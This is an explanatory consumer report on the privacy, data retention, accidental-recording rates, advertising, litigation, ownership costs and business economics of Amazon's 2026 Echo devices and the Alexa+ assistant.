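Even after someone deletes a request, Amazon may keep records of the products they searched for and the actions Alexa took, as well as copies it no longer links to an account. It can also keep using models it trained on the data. This policy is long-standing. Silicon Republic's *Amazon keeps some of your Alexa data indefinitely* (2019) reported that Amazon had confirmed it in reply to questions from US senator Chris Coons.

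Amazon employs people to check an "extremely small sample" of interactions, but doesn't say how large the sample is. Customers in Japan alone interacted with Alexa about ten billion times a year before Alexa+ arrived there. If reviewers checked one in 100,000 of those interactions, they would check 100,000 a year. Amazon says owners can exclude their recordings from manual review in the same settings where they can delete them.

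Joining Alexa+ switches on Follow Up Mode, which lets people continue a conversation without repeating the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may then mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a request. Owners can turn the mode off by voice.

Alexa+ may also share details from earlier conversations with the outside companies that provide its skills. In Amazon's example, a music service making a holiday playlist might learn that the user had talked about snorkelling gear and beaches. These companies don't receive the recordings.

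Echo models that can control lights offline upload recordings of those requests when the connection returns, so disconnecting a speaker from the internet doesn't necessarily keep requests private.

Through the smart home hub in the new Echo Dot, Alexa may also receive the status of connected devices when nobody is speaking to it, such as the new setting when someone turns a thermostat by hand. Owners can delete this stored history or set it to expire after 3 or 18 months. If they choose automatic deletion, Amazon may still keep a summary, for example that a certain lamp is often on in the evening.

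### Camera images and presence

The missing retention period for visual questions matters because the pictures can show private details. Amazon's *Identify Objects with Alexa+ Visual Input*, a help page for Echo Show owners, suggests asking for advice on an outfit or on decorating a room. These pictures could include a person's body, a child in the background or letters on a table.

Amazon says it stores pictures that people send to Alexa+ by email or through the app, and that it may keep a description of a picture after the user deletes it. Amazon might treat pictures from an Echo's camera the same way, but it hasn't confirmed this.

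Earlier Echo screens analyse some images without uploading them. For example, an Echo Show can start a routine when someone walks in, and Amazon says all the image processing for this happens on the device. The device still sends a message to Amazon's servers that it has detected a person.

Live view sends video to the cloud, and everyone in the owner's household can use it. It is on by default on some Echo models, while on others someone has to enable home monitoring first. Whether it is on by default on the Echo Studio is unconfirmed. Turning off Drop In, Alexa's intercom feature, may not turn off live view, so an owner who wants both off would need to check each setting.

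By default, Amazon encrypts calls between Alexa devices, including video calls, from end to end, so only the devices on the call can decode them. Captions and some group features require Amazon's servers to decode a call temporarily, but Amazon says it doesn't store the content.

According to the FAQs, a device using ultrasonic presence detection analyses the echoes itself and sends no audio, only a signal that someone is there. Amazon's description of Omnisense left this out. A few weeks of these signals could still show when a household gets up, leaves for work and goes to bed. Owners of the 2025 Echo Show models can switch off presence detection without turning off the microphones, as Amazon's *Turn Presence Detection Off or On with Your Echo Show 8* explains.

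### Sleep and faces in photographs

Popa reports that sleep sensing on the Echo Time is off until the owner turns it on. The sensor needs the microphones to pick up its echoes, so turning off the microphones presumably stops sleep sensing.

The rule for presence detection is the closest guide to how the clock handles breathing data, but it may not apply to them. The lack of a sleep history in the app doesn't settle the question either, because Amazon could store the data without displaying them. A partner who shares the bed has less control than the owner, who can turn on the feature without the partner's agreement.

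The Alexa Photo Frame shows pictures that are already stored on Amazon's servers, so the main privacy question is how Amazon Photos analyses the faces in them. Owners can turn off image recognition in Amazon Photos, though the frame would then probably be worse at finding pictures of a particular person. Relatives and friends who appear in the pictures can't change this setting themselves and would have to ask the owner.

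### Does the Home Camera have a shutter?

It is unconfirmed whether the Echo Studio's camera has a physical shutter, a cover that slides over the lens. Popa and Kerns don't mention one in their launch reports. Several earlier Echo devices had one, including the Echo Show 5. Amazon's *Enable or Disable the Camera on Your Echo Show 8*, which also covers the 2025 Echo Show 11, describes a button that turns off the microphones and camera together and a setting that turns off only the camera.

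On Echo devices with a camera, a button disconnects power to the microphones and camera and turns on a red light. If the circuit works as Amazon describes, someone who hacked the software could not switch the camera back on. But the owner has to trust the light to know that the camera is off, whereas a shutter visibly covers the lens.

A shutter also leaves the microphones on. Pressing the button on an Echo Studio disables voice control, which is a lot to lose for someone who only wants privacy while dressing. Some Echo devices let owners turn off just the camera in the Alexa app, but this relies on software. Opaque tape over the lens would do much the same job as a shutter.

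The indicator that shows when images go to the cloud can alert someone in the room to a live view session, but only if they are looking at the speaker, and only after the video has started. Amazon offers a delay on the Echo Show that blurs the first few seconds. This would be useful on the Studio too, particularly in homes where one person might use the camera to watch another.

The Studio without a camera avoids all of this, and no software update can add a camera later.

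### How often does Alexa record by accident?

Amazon calls an accidental activation a "false wake". Some of the best figures on how often this happens come from a Seattle lawsuit. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites plaintiffs' evidence that suggested one to three false wakes per device per month, and hundreds of millions in total since Amazon introduced Alexa.

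The court also said that a device decides about 2.4 million times a month whether it has heard the wake word, and that roughly one decision in a million is a false wake, or 2.4 a month. It also put false wakes at about 1% of recordings. That would mean 100 to 300 recordings a month, or three to ten a day, which is plausible for a family speaker, so the three figures are consistent.

Averages are a poor guide to how often false wakes happen in a particular home. The judge, Robert Lasnik, pointed out that they could happen daily in a family that has a member called Alexa or owns a Lexus.

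A laboratory experiment produced a much higher rate. For *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois and colleagues twice played 134 hours of television from 12 series near smart speakers of several brands in the US and Britain. In the worst case, a speaker activated 0.95 times an hour without anyone saying its wake word. On some devices, one in ten of these activations lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to record a few sentences.

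At 0.95 activations an hour, four hours of television a day would cause about 114 activations a month. This differs greatly from the court's figures, but the experiment measured the worst case during constant dialogue, while the court's figures are an average for Echo devices in homes that are quiet for much of the day.

Neither source covers the October 2026 devices. The AZ3 chip may have reduced false wakes, but Amazon's claim of better wake word detection isn't enough to show that. Follow Up Mode could increase accidental recordings, because Alexa might record a remark meant for someone else after a genuine request. A count of false wakes would not include those recordings.

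### From a request to an advertisement

Amazon says it uses Alexa requests to choose ads. According to the FAQs, someone who asks Alexa to order paper towels might see or hear ads for cleaning products.

In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2023), Umar Iqbal and colleagues measured how using Alexa affects the amount advertisers bid to show someone ads on the web. They created simulated users who each used Alexa skills from a different category, such as fashion, and compared the bids for them with those for a user without such a history. Some bids were up to 30 times as high.

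That is the largest difference, not the average, but it is hard to explain unless information about the users' interests reached the advertising market. Amazon disputed the study's conclusions and said it doesn't share Alexa requests with advertising networks. The study and Amazon could both be right, because a company can put someone in a group labelled "interested in fashion" and let advertisers bid to reach that group without giving them any of that person's requests.

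The study tested skills on the older Alexa. Alexa+ encourages longer conversations, which could reveal more about a person's interests, but no comparable measurements exist for it yet.

Owners can tell Amazon not to base Alexa ads on their interests, and can separately ask outside developers not to, but they will still get ads. Developers also still receive an advertising ID, a code that distinguishes one user from another, for purposes such as limiting repeated ads. Owners can reset this ID.

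### The Federal Trade Commission cases

On 31 May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced two settlements with Amazon companies, one of them over children's Alexa recordings. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept these recordings indefinitely by default and failed to delete all the data when parents asked, sometimes keeping the transcripts. Amazon paid a $25 million penalty and accepted a permanent injunction, according to Loevy's *Rogers v Amazon Complaint* (2026), a filing in a newer lawsuit against the company.

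Amazon denied breaking the law and said it had built Alexa with strong privacy protections. The settlement required it to delete inactive child accounts. Amazon now removes children's profiles after 18 months without activity, although parents can opt out. It still uses children's recordings to train its models and keeps them for parents to review.

The other case was against Ring, Amazon's maker of doorbells and security cameras. The FTC alleged that Ring had let every employee and contractor see customers' private videos, and that poor security had allowed hackers to take over cameras. Ring paid $5.8 million and had to delete some data, including material derived from videos its staff had improperly viewed. Ring said it had fixed the problems years earlier, well before the FTC began to investigate.

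The Ring case is a good reason to ask who inside Amazon can access a camera's video, which owners can't tell from an indicator on the speaker. The case doesn't show that Amazon's staff can access the Echo Studio's video.

### The setting that Amazon withdrew

Critics also cite Amazon's decision to end local voice processing on 28 March 2025. The Independent reported that around 0.03% of Echo users had the setting turned on. That low figure is weak evidence that people didn't care, because only a few models supported the setting and it was off by default.

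Amazon replaced an earlier privacy option with the option not to save recordings. Malwarebytes' *Amazon disables privacy option* (2025) recommended turning on the new option, but questioned whether Amazon's promise to delete the audio was enough. Startup Daily (2025) went further, saying Amazon would store recordings long enough to train its AI. Amazon's current terms support a narrower criticism, since Amazon keeps transcripts, rather than recordings, for 30 days and may use them for improvement.

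Amazon says its new AI features need the cloud, but that doesn't explain why a speaker that could already turn speech into text had to stop doing so, since it could have uploaded only the text. Iqbal, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, said in the university's *How Alexa is listening* that there were "options that are more user- and privacy-friendly".

### Two class actions

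The plaintiffs in the Seattle lawsuit, *Garner v. Amazon*, filed in 2021, accuse Amazon of recording private conversations and misleading people about how it uses and keeps the recordings. Amazon denies wrongdoing and says Alexa has safeguards against accidental recording, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Alexa's alleged secret recordings get parent Amazon in trouble*.

In July 2025, Judge Lasnik let people who had registered an Alexa device sue Amazon as a nationwide class. He did not allow a class for people who merely lived with a device, because they had no workable way to count the unauthorised recordings of each person, as MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025) explained.

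The case became much smaller on 31 March 2026, when Lasnik dismissed the consumer protection claim, which was the basis of the class action. He found that Amazon had disclosed false wakes and its general use of recordings. For the ruling, he assumed that Amazon had not always deleted audio on request and that some of its statements had been misleading. But none of the plaintiffs said they had tried to delete anything, and they offered no evidence that they had read the statements, so they could not show that the alleged deception had harmed them.

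So Amazon won without having to prove that deletion worked. The plaintiffs asked Lasnik in April to reinstate the claim, and Amazon opposed the request on 15 May, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*. As of 5 December 2026, there is no sign of a decision. Three people who did not register a device can still pursue individual wiretapping claims over false wakes.

The other class action concerns Voice ID. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to give written notice and get written consent before collecting a voiceprint or face scan. The plaintiffs argue that Amazon made voiceprints without doing so, which Amazon denies. A federal judge certified the class in November 2025. *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025), a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, put it at 1.2 million people.

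The law sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Assuming one violation per person, Amazon could owe between $1.2 billion and $6 billion if it lost to the whole class. Such sums give both sides a reason to settle. Levine (2025), in *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit*, reports that a first mediation failed in February 2026 and that the court scheduled a second for 29 October, the day after Amazon announced its new devices. The outcome of the second mediation is unconfirmed.

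### Guests and children

A guest can't open the owner's Alexa app to find or delete a recording, but the owner can play it back. Under Amazon's terms, the person who registers a device accepts them for everyone who uses it. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington did not let Amazon enforce this provision against the three remaining plaintiffs because their claims rest on wiretapping laws, not a contract.

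Lasnik distinguished between commands and private conversations under Washington state law. Someone who deliberately asks Alexa a question consents to the recording, because Alexa can't work without it. Someone whose conversation wakes Alexa by mistake has not consented, unless they knew this could happen and stayed near the device anyway. One plaintiff could therefore sue only over recordings from before she joined the lawsuit. By the same reasoning, a guest who doesn't know this can happen may have a stronger claim than the owner.

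Illinois's biometric privacy law can also protect people who have never used the product, which is relevant to the Alexa Photo Frame. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under it over software that recognised faces in users' photographs. Texas has a similar law on face and voice data, but only its attorney general can enforce it. In the European Union, companies generally need explicit consent to use such data to identify someone.

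US law requires online services aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's permission before collecting their data. Updated federal rules, which companies had to follow from April 2026, add voiceprints and face templates to the protected data and forbid keeping children's data indefinitely.

Amazon asks for a parent's permission when someone sets up its children's service on an Echo. If the service is on for the whole device, it applies to everyone who speaks to the device. A parent can instead create a Voice ID for the child, but Alexa doesn't always recognise the voice, and when it doesn't, the parental controls don't apply. A visiting child has no Voice ID and would get the adult version of Alexa unless the owner has turned on the children's service for the whole device.

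## What do the devices cost to own, and how does Amazon earn from them?

Households that already have Prime pay little beyond the purchase price of an October 2026 device. Everyone else has to pay for Alexa+, join Prime or do without the new assistant.

### With and without Prime

In the US, Amazon charges $14.99 a month or $139 a year for Prime. *Alexa+ is now available* (Amazon, 2026) lists Alexa+ alone at $19.99 a month, or $239.88 a year, which is about $10 less than an Echo Studio with Home Camera. The table shows each device's total cost over three years, based on its US launch price and today's fees.

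| Device | Household already has Prime | Household joins Prime for Alexa+ | Household pays for Alexa+ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo Dot | $99.99 | $516.99 | $819.63 |
| Echo Time or Alexa Photo Frame | $199.99 | $616.99 | $919.63 |
| Echo Studio with Home Camera | $249.99 | $666.99 | $969.63 |
| Echo Show 16 | $499.99 | $916.99 | $1,219.63 |

Either fee covers the whole household and all its Alexa devices, so a second speaker doesn't add another fee. A speaker that draws three watts around the clock would use about 26 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, which costs roughly $5 at typical US prices.

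Paying for Alexa+ alone makes little sense in the US, because an annual Prime membership includes it, costs $100.88 less per year, and also covers free delivery, films and music. Amazon probably set the separate price mainly to make Prime look like a bargain.

In Germany, Alexa+ is free for buyers of the new devices during early access. After that, people without Prime will pay €22.99 a month, according to Hüber's *Echo Studio mit Home-Kamera & Echo Dot im Test*. That is €275.88 a year, more than the €259.99 list price of the Echo Studio with Home Camera. The speaker and one year of Alexa+ would cost €535.87. The subscription does not start automatically.

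Prime may become more expensive. Amazon raised the US price by $20 a year in 2014, 2018 and 2022. In September, Money Talks News' *Is an Amazon Prime Price Hike Coming?* (2026) described another increase as possible, after Amazon had raised the price in another country. An extra $20 a year would add $60 to the middle column of the table.

### What an owner loses without Alexa+

Owners who don't pay presumably go back to the older Alexa, which can still play music, set timers and control lights. On the Echo Studio with Home Camera, they would lose the ability to ask about what the camera sees, though they may still be able to check on the room from the app. It is unconfirmed how the Alexa Photo Frame would choose pictures without Alexa+.

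They would also lose the more flexible conversation. The reviewer in Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025) had to use a lamp's exact name with the older Alexa and give it commands one at a time. Alexa+ understood "the light over the sink" and could handle the lights, thermostat and blinds in one request. It also created a routine from a spoken description, which previously meant filling in a form in the app.

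Amazon offers a free version of Alexa+ to people without Prime, but outside Fire TV it is a text chat with limited use, on the web and in the phone app. Alexa+ has been free on current Fire TV devices in the US since 19 August 2026, though TechRepublic's *Amazon Makes Alexa+ Free on Fire TV* notes that Echo devices and some advanced Fire TV functions still require Prime or the paid plan. *Amazon making Alexa+ free on every Fire TV, no Prime needed* (Kantra, 2026) explains that Fire TV owners without Prime or the paid plan previously had the older Alexa. A household without Prime can therefore try Alexa+ on its television with a $39.99 Fire TV Stick before paying $239.88 a year to use it on a speaker. The Echo Show 16 is an Echo with Fire TV built in, and Amazon has not confirmed that the free offer covers it.

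### Is Alexa+ a good assistant?

The Consumer Reports reviewer used Alexa+ at home for several weeks in late 2025 and found it much better than the older Alexa. It understood his five-year-old son almost every time, despite the pauses and repeated words that used to confuse Alexa. It correctly added a calendar event for the first and third Tuesdays of every month and booked a restaurant table. He had been moving his smart home away from Alexa but stopped because of Alexa+.

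But it also made mistakes that would matter to someone relying on it. It gave the wrong day for a snowstorm. When the reviewer ordered an Uber, it got both his home address and the destination wrong, although it stated his home address correctly when he asked. It recalled a recipe he had uploaded, but two weeks later it needed several prompts to find it. He also called the Alexa app "hot garbage" because its smart home controls were slow and unreliable.

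Other early users had similar problems. Advisor Perspectives (2025), which republished a Bloomberg interview with Panay, mentions complaints about misunderstood commands and household appliances that no longer worked with Alexa. Panay acknowledged that the change was "not an easy transition".

These judgements date from early access, and Amazon has had a year to fix the faults. In October 2026, *Amazon launches premium Alexa tablets to take on Apple and Samsung* (Herrera, 2026) still described Alexa+ as overshadowed by the leading chatbots, though it was judging the assistant's standing and not testing its accuracy. Errors like the Uber one may now be rarer, but that error is still a good reason to check any booking or order before confirming it.

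### Discounts within a month

Amazon cut the prices of the new devices almost immediately. These are the German prices that Hüber listed a month after the launch:

| Device | List price | Black Friday price | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo Dot | €104.99 | €54.99 | 48% |
| Kids Echo Dot | €114.99 | €54.99 | 52% |
| Echo Studio with Home Camera | €259.99 | €184.99 | 29% |
| Echo Studio without a camera | €239.99 | €174.99 | 27% |

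The sale also narrowed some price gaps between models. The Kids version of the Echo Dot normally costs €10 more than the standard one but was the same price during the sale, and the extra charge for the Studio's camera fell from €20 to €10. At €54.99 each, five Echo Dots cost about as much as a year of Alexa+ without Prime.

US prices fell too. *Even Amazon's Brand-New Echo Time Isn't Safe From Black Friday Discounts* (Tilleli, 2026) reported that the Echo Time was 25% off, at about $150, by 20 November. A week later, *Amazon's Near-Free Alexa Smart Speaker?* (Coles, 2026) advertised a half-price Echo Dot, which would be about $50 for the new model or $40 for the 2022 one. Discounts on the wider range were up to 58%, according to TechRadar's *You can save up to 58% on Amazon Echo devices*. *Amazon Echo Studio Gets Another Price Cut, Dropping Below Last Week's Low* (Falak, 2026) described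 a second reduction within two weeks, so waiting could save buyers money even during the sales.

A percentage discount also depends on the list price, which Amazon can change. Herrera (2026) reports in *Amazon quietly hiked prices on Echo, Fire TV, Kindle, and eero overnight* that Amazon raised the price of the 2022 Echo Dot from $49.99 to $79.99 on the night before 21 August 2026. A week later, Tilleli (2026), in *Amazon Raised Echo-Series Speaker Prices*, advertised the same speaker as "31% off" at $55, which was $5 more than its full price before the increase.

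Buyers are therefore better off comparing the devices' current prices, and ideally their prices over the past year. Amazon has promised more promotions throughout the year, so someone who doesn't need an Echo immediately has little reason to pay the list price.

### Compared with Google and Apple

At list price, the Echo Dot's closest rival is the Google Home Speaker, which Google announced at $99.99 in October 2025 and had not raised in price by August 2026. Apple sold the HomePod mini for $99 for years but raised its price in summer 2026. At half price, the new Echo Dot would be much cheaper than either, unless they were also on sale.

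Google's Gemini for Home answers ordinary requests without a subscription. At its launch in 2025, Google put Gemini Live, a mode for longer conversations, in a paid plan that started at $10 a month, half the price of Alexa+ without Prime. Apple charges nothing extra for Siri. The Echo Dot is therefore the best value for Prime members, while people without Prime can get a modern assistant from Google for less.

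In the Consumer Reports test, Alexa+ failed for weeks to recognise a motorised curtain that Siri controlled without difficulty, although the reviewer considered Siri much less intelligent overall. He had only just received access to Gemini for Home, so his review isn't enough to judge which of the newer assistants is best.

The smart home equipment a buyer already owns may matter more than the assistant. All three speakers can control Matter devices and connect to Thread, but only the Echo Dot can control older Zigbee lamps without a separate hub.

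### The business that lost $25 billion

Amazon originally planned to sell Echo speakers cheaply and earn money from what their owners bought later. Mobile World Live reports a comparison with Gillette's practice of selling razor handles at a low price and making its profit on the blades. But unlike a razor handle, an Echo is useful without further purchases, and many owners used it mainly for free functions such as timers, alarms and weather reports. "We worried we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer," a former employee told the Wall Street Journal.

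The newspaper reported that the devices division lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. This fits an earlier report, cited by Fortune (2022), of annual operating losses above $5 billion. Both figures cover the whole division, which also makes Kindle and Fire TV products, so the loss on Echo alone is unclear.

Amazon kept investing partly because its internal figures gave what GeekWire calls a "rosy view" of how much the devices contributed to other sales. That contribution is hard to measure. Echo owners may spend more at Amazon than other people, but keen Amazon customers are also more likely to buy an Echo, so Amazon would need to know what those owners would have spent without one.

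In the Bloomberg interview of October 2025, Panay said that the division was still losing money overall but that some product lines were profitable and others were moving toward profit. He wanted to "make devices the next big business at Amazon", partly by selling more expensive products with higher margins. Amazon has not published a profit figure for the division since then.

### Does Amazon profit from the hardware?

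The $99.99 Echo Dot and the $499.99 Echo Show 16 fit Panay's plan, but Amazon doesn't disclose what they cost to make. The Black Friday discounts make a profit on the Dot less likely. German prices include 19% sales tax, so a Dot sold for €54.99 leaves about €46 to cover parts, assembly, shipping and software.

Memory chips have also become more expensive because of a shortage, caused largely by demand for AI data centres. Amazon told Herrera in August that it had absorbed the higher costs for as long as it could. Amazon is building many of these data centres itself and expects to spend $220 billion on capital investments in 2026, so its spending on cloud AI is helping to raise the cost of its own speakers.

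### Prime membership

Amazon's clearest way to earn from Alexa+ is through Prime. According to Herrera's October report, Amazon tied the assistant to Prime when it became clear that Alexa+ could not be profitable on its own. Customer Experience Dive describes the decision as part of a wider effort by large retailers to increase sales through memberships.

A small drop in cancellations could be worth a lot. If Alexa+ persuaded one in 50 members to stay for another year, the extra fees would average $2.78 per member. But Amazon has not published evidence that Alexa+ members cancel less often or spend more, and it has not said how many people subscribe to Alexa+.

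Members pay the same whether they make one request a day or 50, but each request uses computing power in a data centre, so heavier use costs Amazon more. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July 2026 that the company would not have enough capacity to meet demand that year. Amazon could therefore have sold some of the computing power behind Alexa+ to AWS customers. This gives it a strong reason to send simple requests to small, cheap models.

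### Shopping, photographs and other subscriptions

The cereal box example appeals to Amazon because an empty box leads to an order from its own shop. The profit on each order would be small. If a household ordered two $5 boxes a month and Amazon kept 5% of the price, it would earn $6 a year. It would gain nothing if the household would otherwise have ordered the cereal in the Amazon app. Amazon doesn't publish its sales through Alexa, and its experience with the older assistant is a reason for doubt. Alexa+ may do better because it makes ordering easier, but this hasn't been shown yet.

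The Alexa Photo Frame could help Amazon keep Prime members. Prime has long included unlimited storage for full-resolution photos, while other customers get five gigabytes free. A library of 20,000 photos at three megabytes each takes up 60 gigabytes, so someone who left Prime would have to pay for storage or move most of the collection. The frame couldn't show the photos that had been moved. Amazon has not disclosed how many people stay in Prime for photo storage.

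Alexa+ can also lead owners to other paid services. Consumer Reports mentions Ring Home Premium, which costs $20 a month and isn't included with Prime. It lets people search their security camera recordings by asking, for example, when the dog last went out.

### Advertising and the growth of the Echo Show

Amazon can show advertisements on Echo displays and also base them on people's requests. The Consumer Reports reviewer complained that ads still took over the whole screen of his Echo Show 15 after the upgrade to Alexa+, and that they were as irrelevant as before. His complaint is good evidence that Amazon sells the space, but it doesn't show how much Amazon earns, and Amazon doesn't report advertising revenue from Echo devices separately. Advertising may also help explain why Alexa+ is free on Fire TV but not on Echo speakers, since every Fire TV has a screen.

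The number of such screens may be rising quickly. Popa reports Amazon's claim that the Echo Show is its fastest-growing Echo line, at more than 25% a year. Amazon did not say how many displays it had sold or whether the growth was in units or revenue.

The difference matters because prices have risen. In August, the price of the Echo Show 11 rose 14%, from $219.99 to $249.99. At the higher price, selling 10% more displays would raise revenue by 25%. The August increase came too late to explain a full year's growth, but the 2025 models were already more expensive than their predecessors. Even if the 25% refers to units, the Echo Show could be the fastest-growing line while sales of other Echo devices fell.
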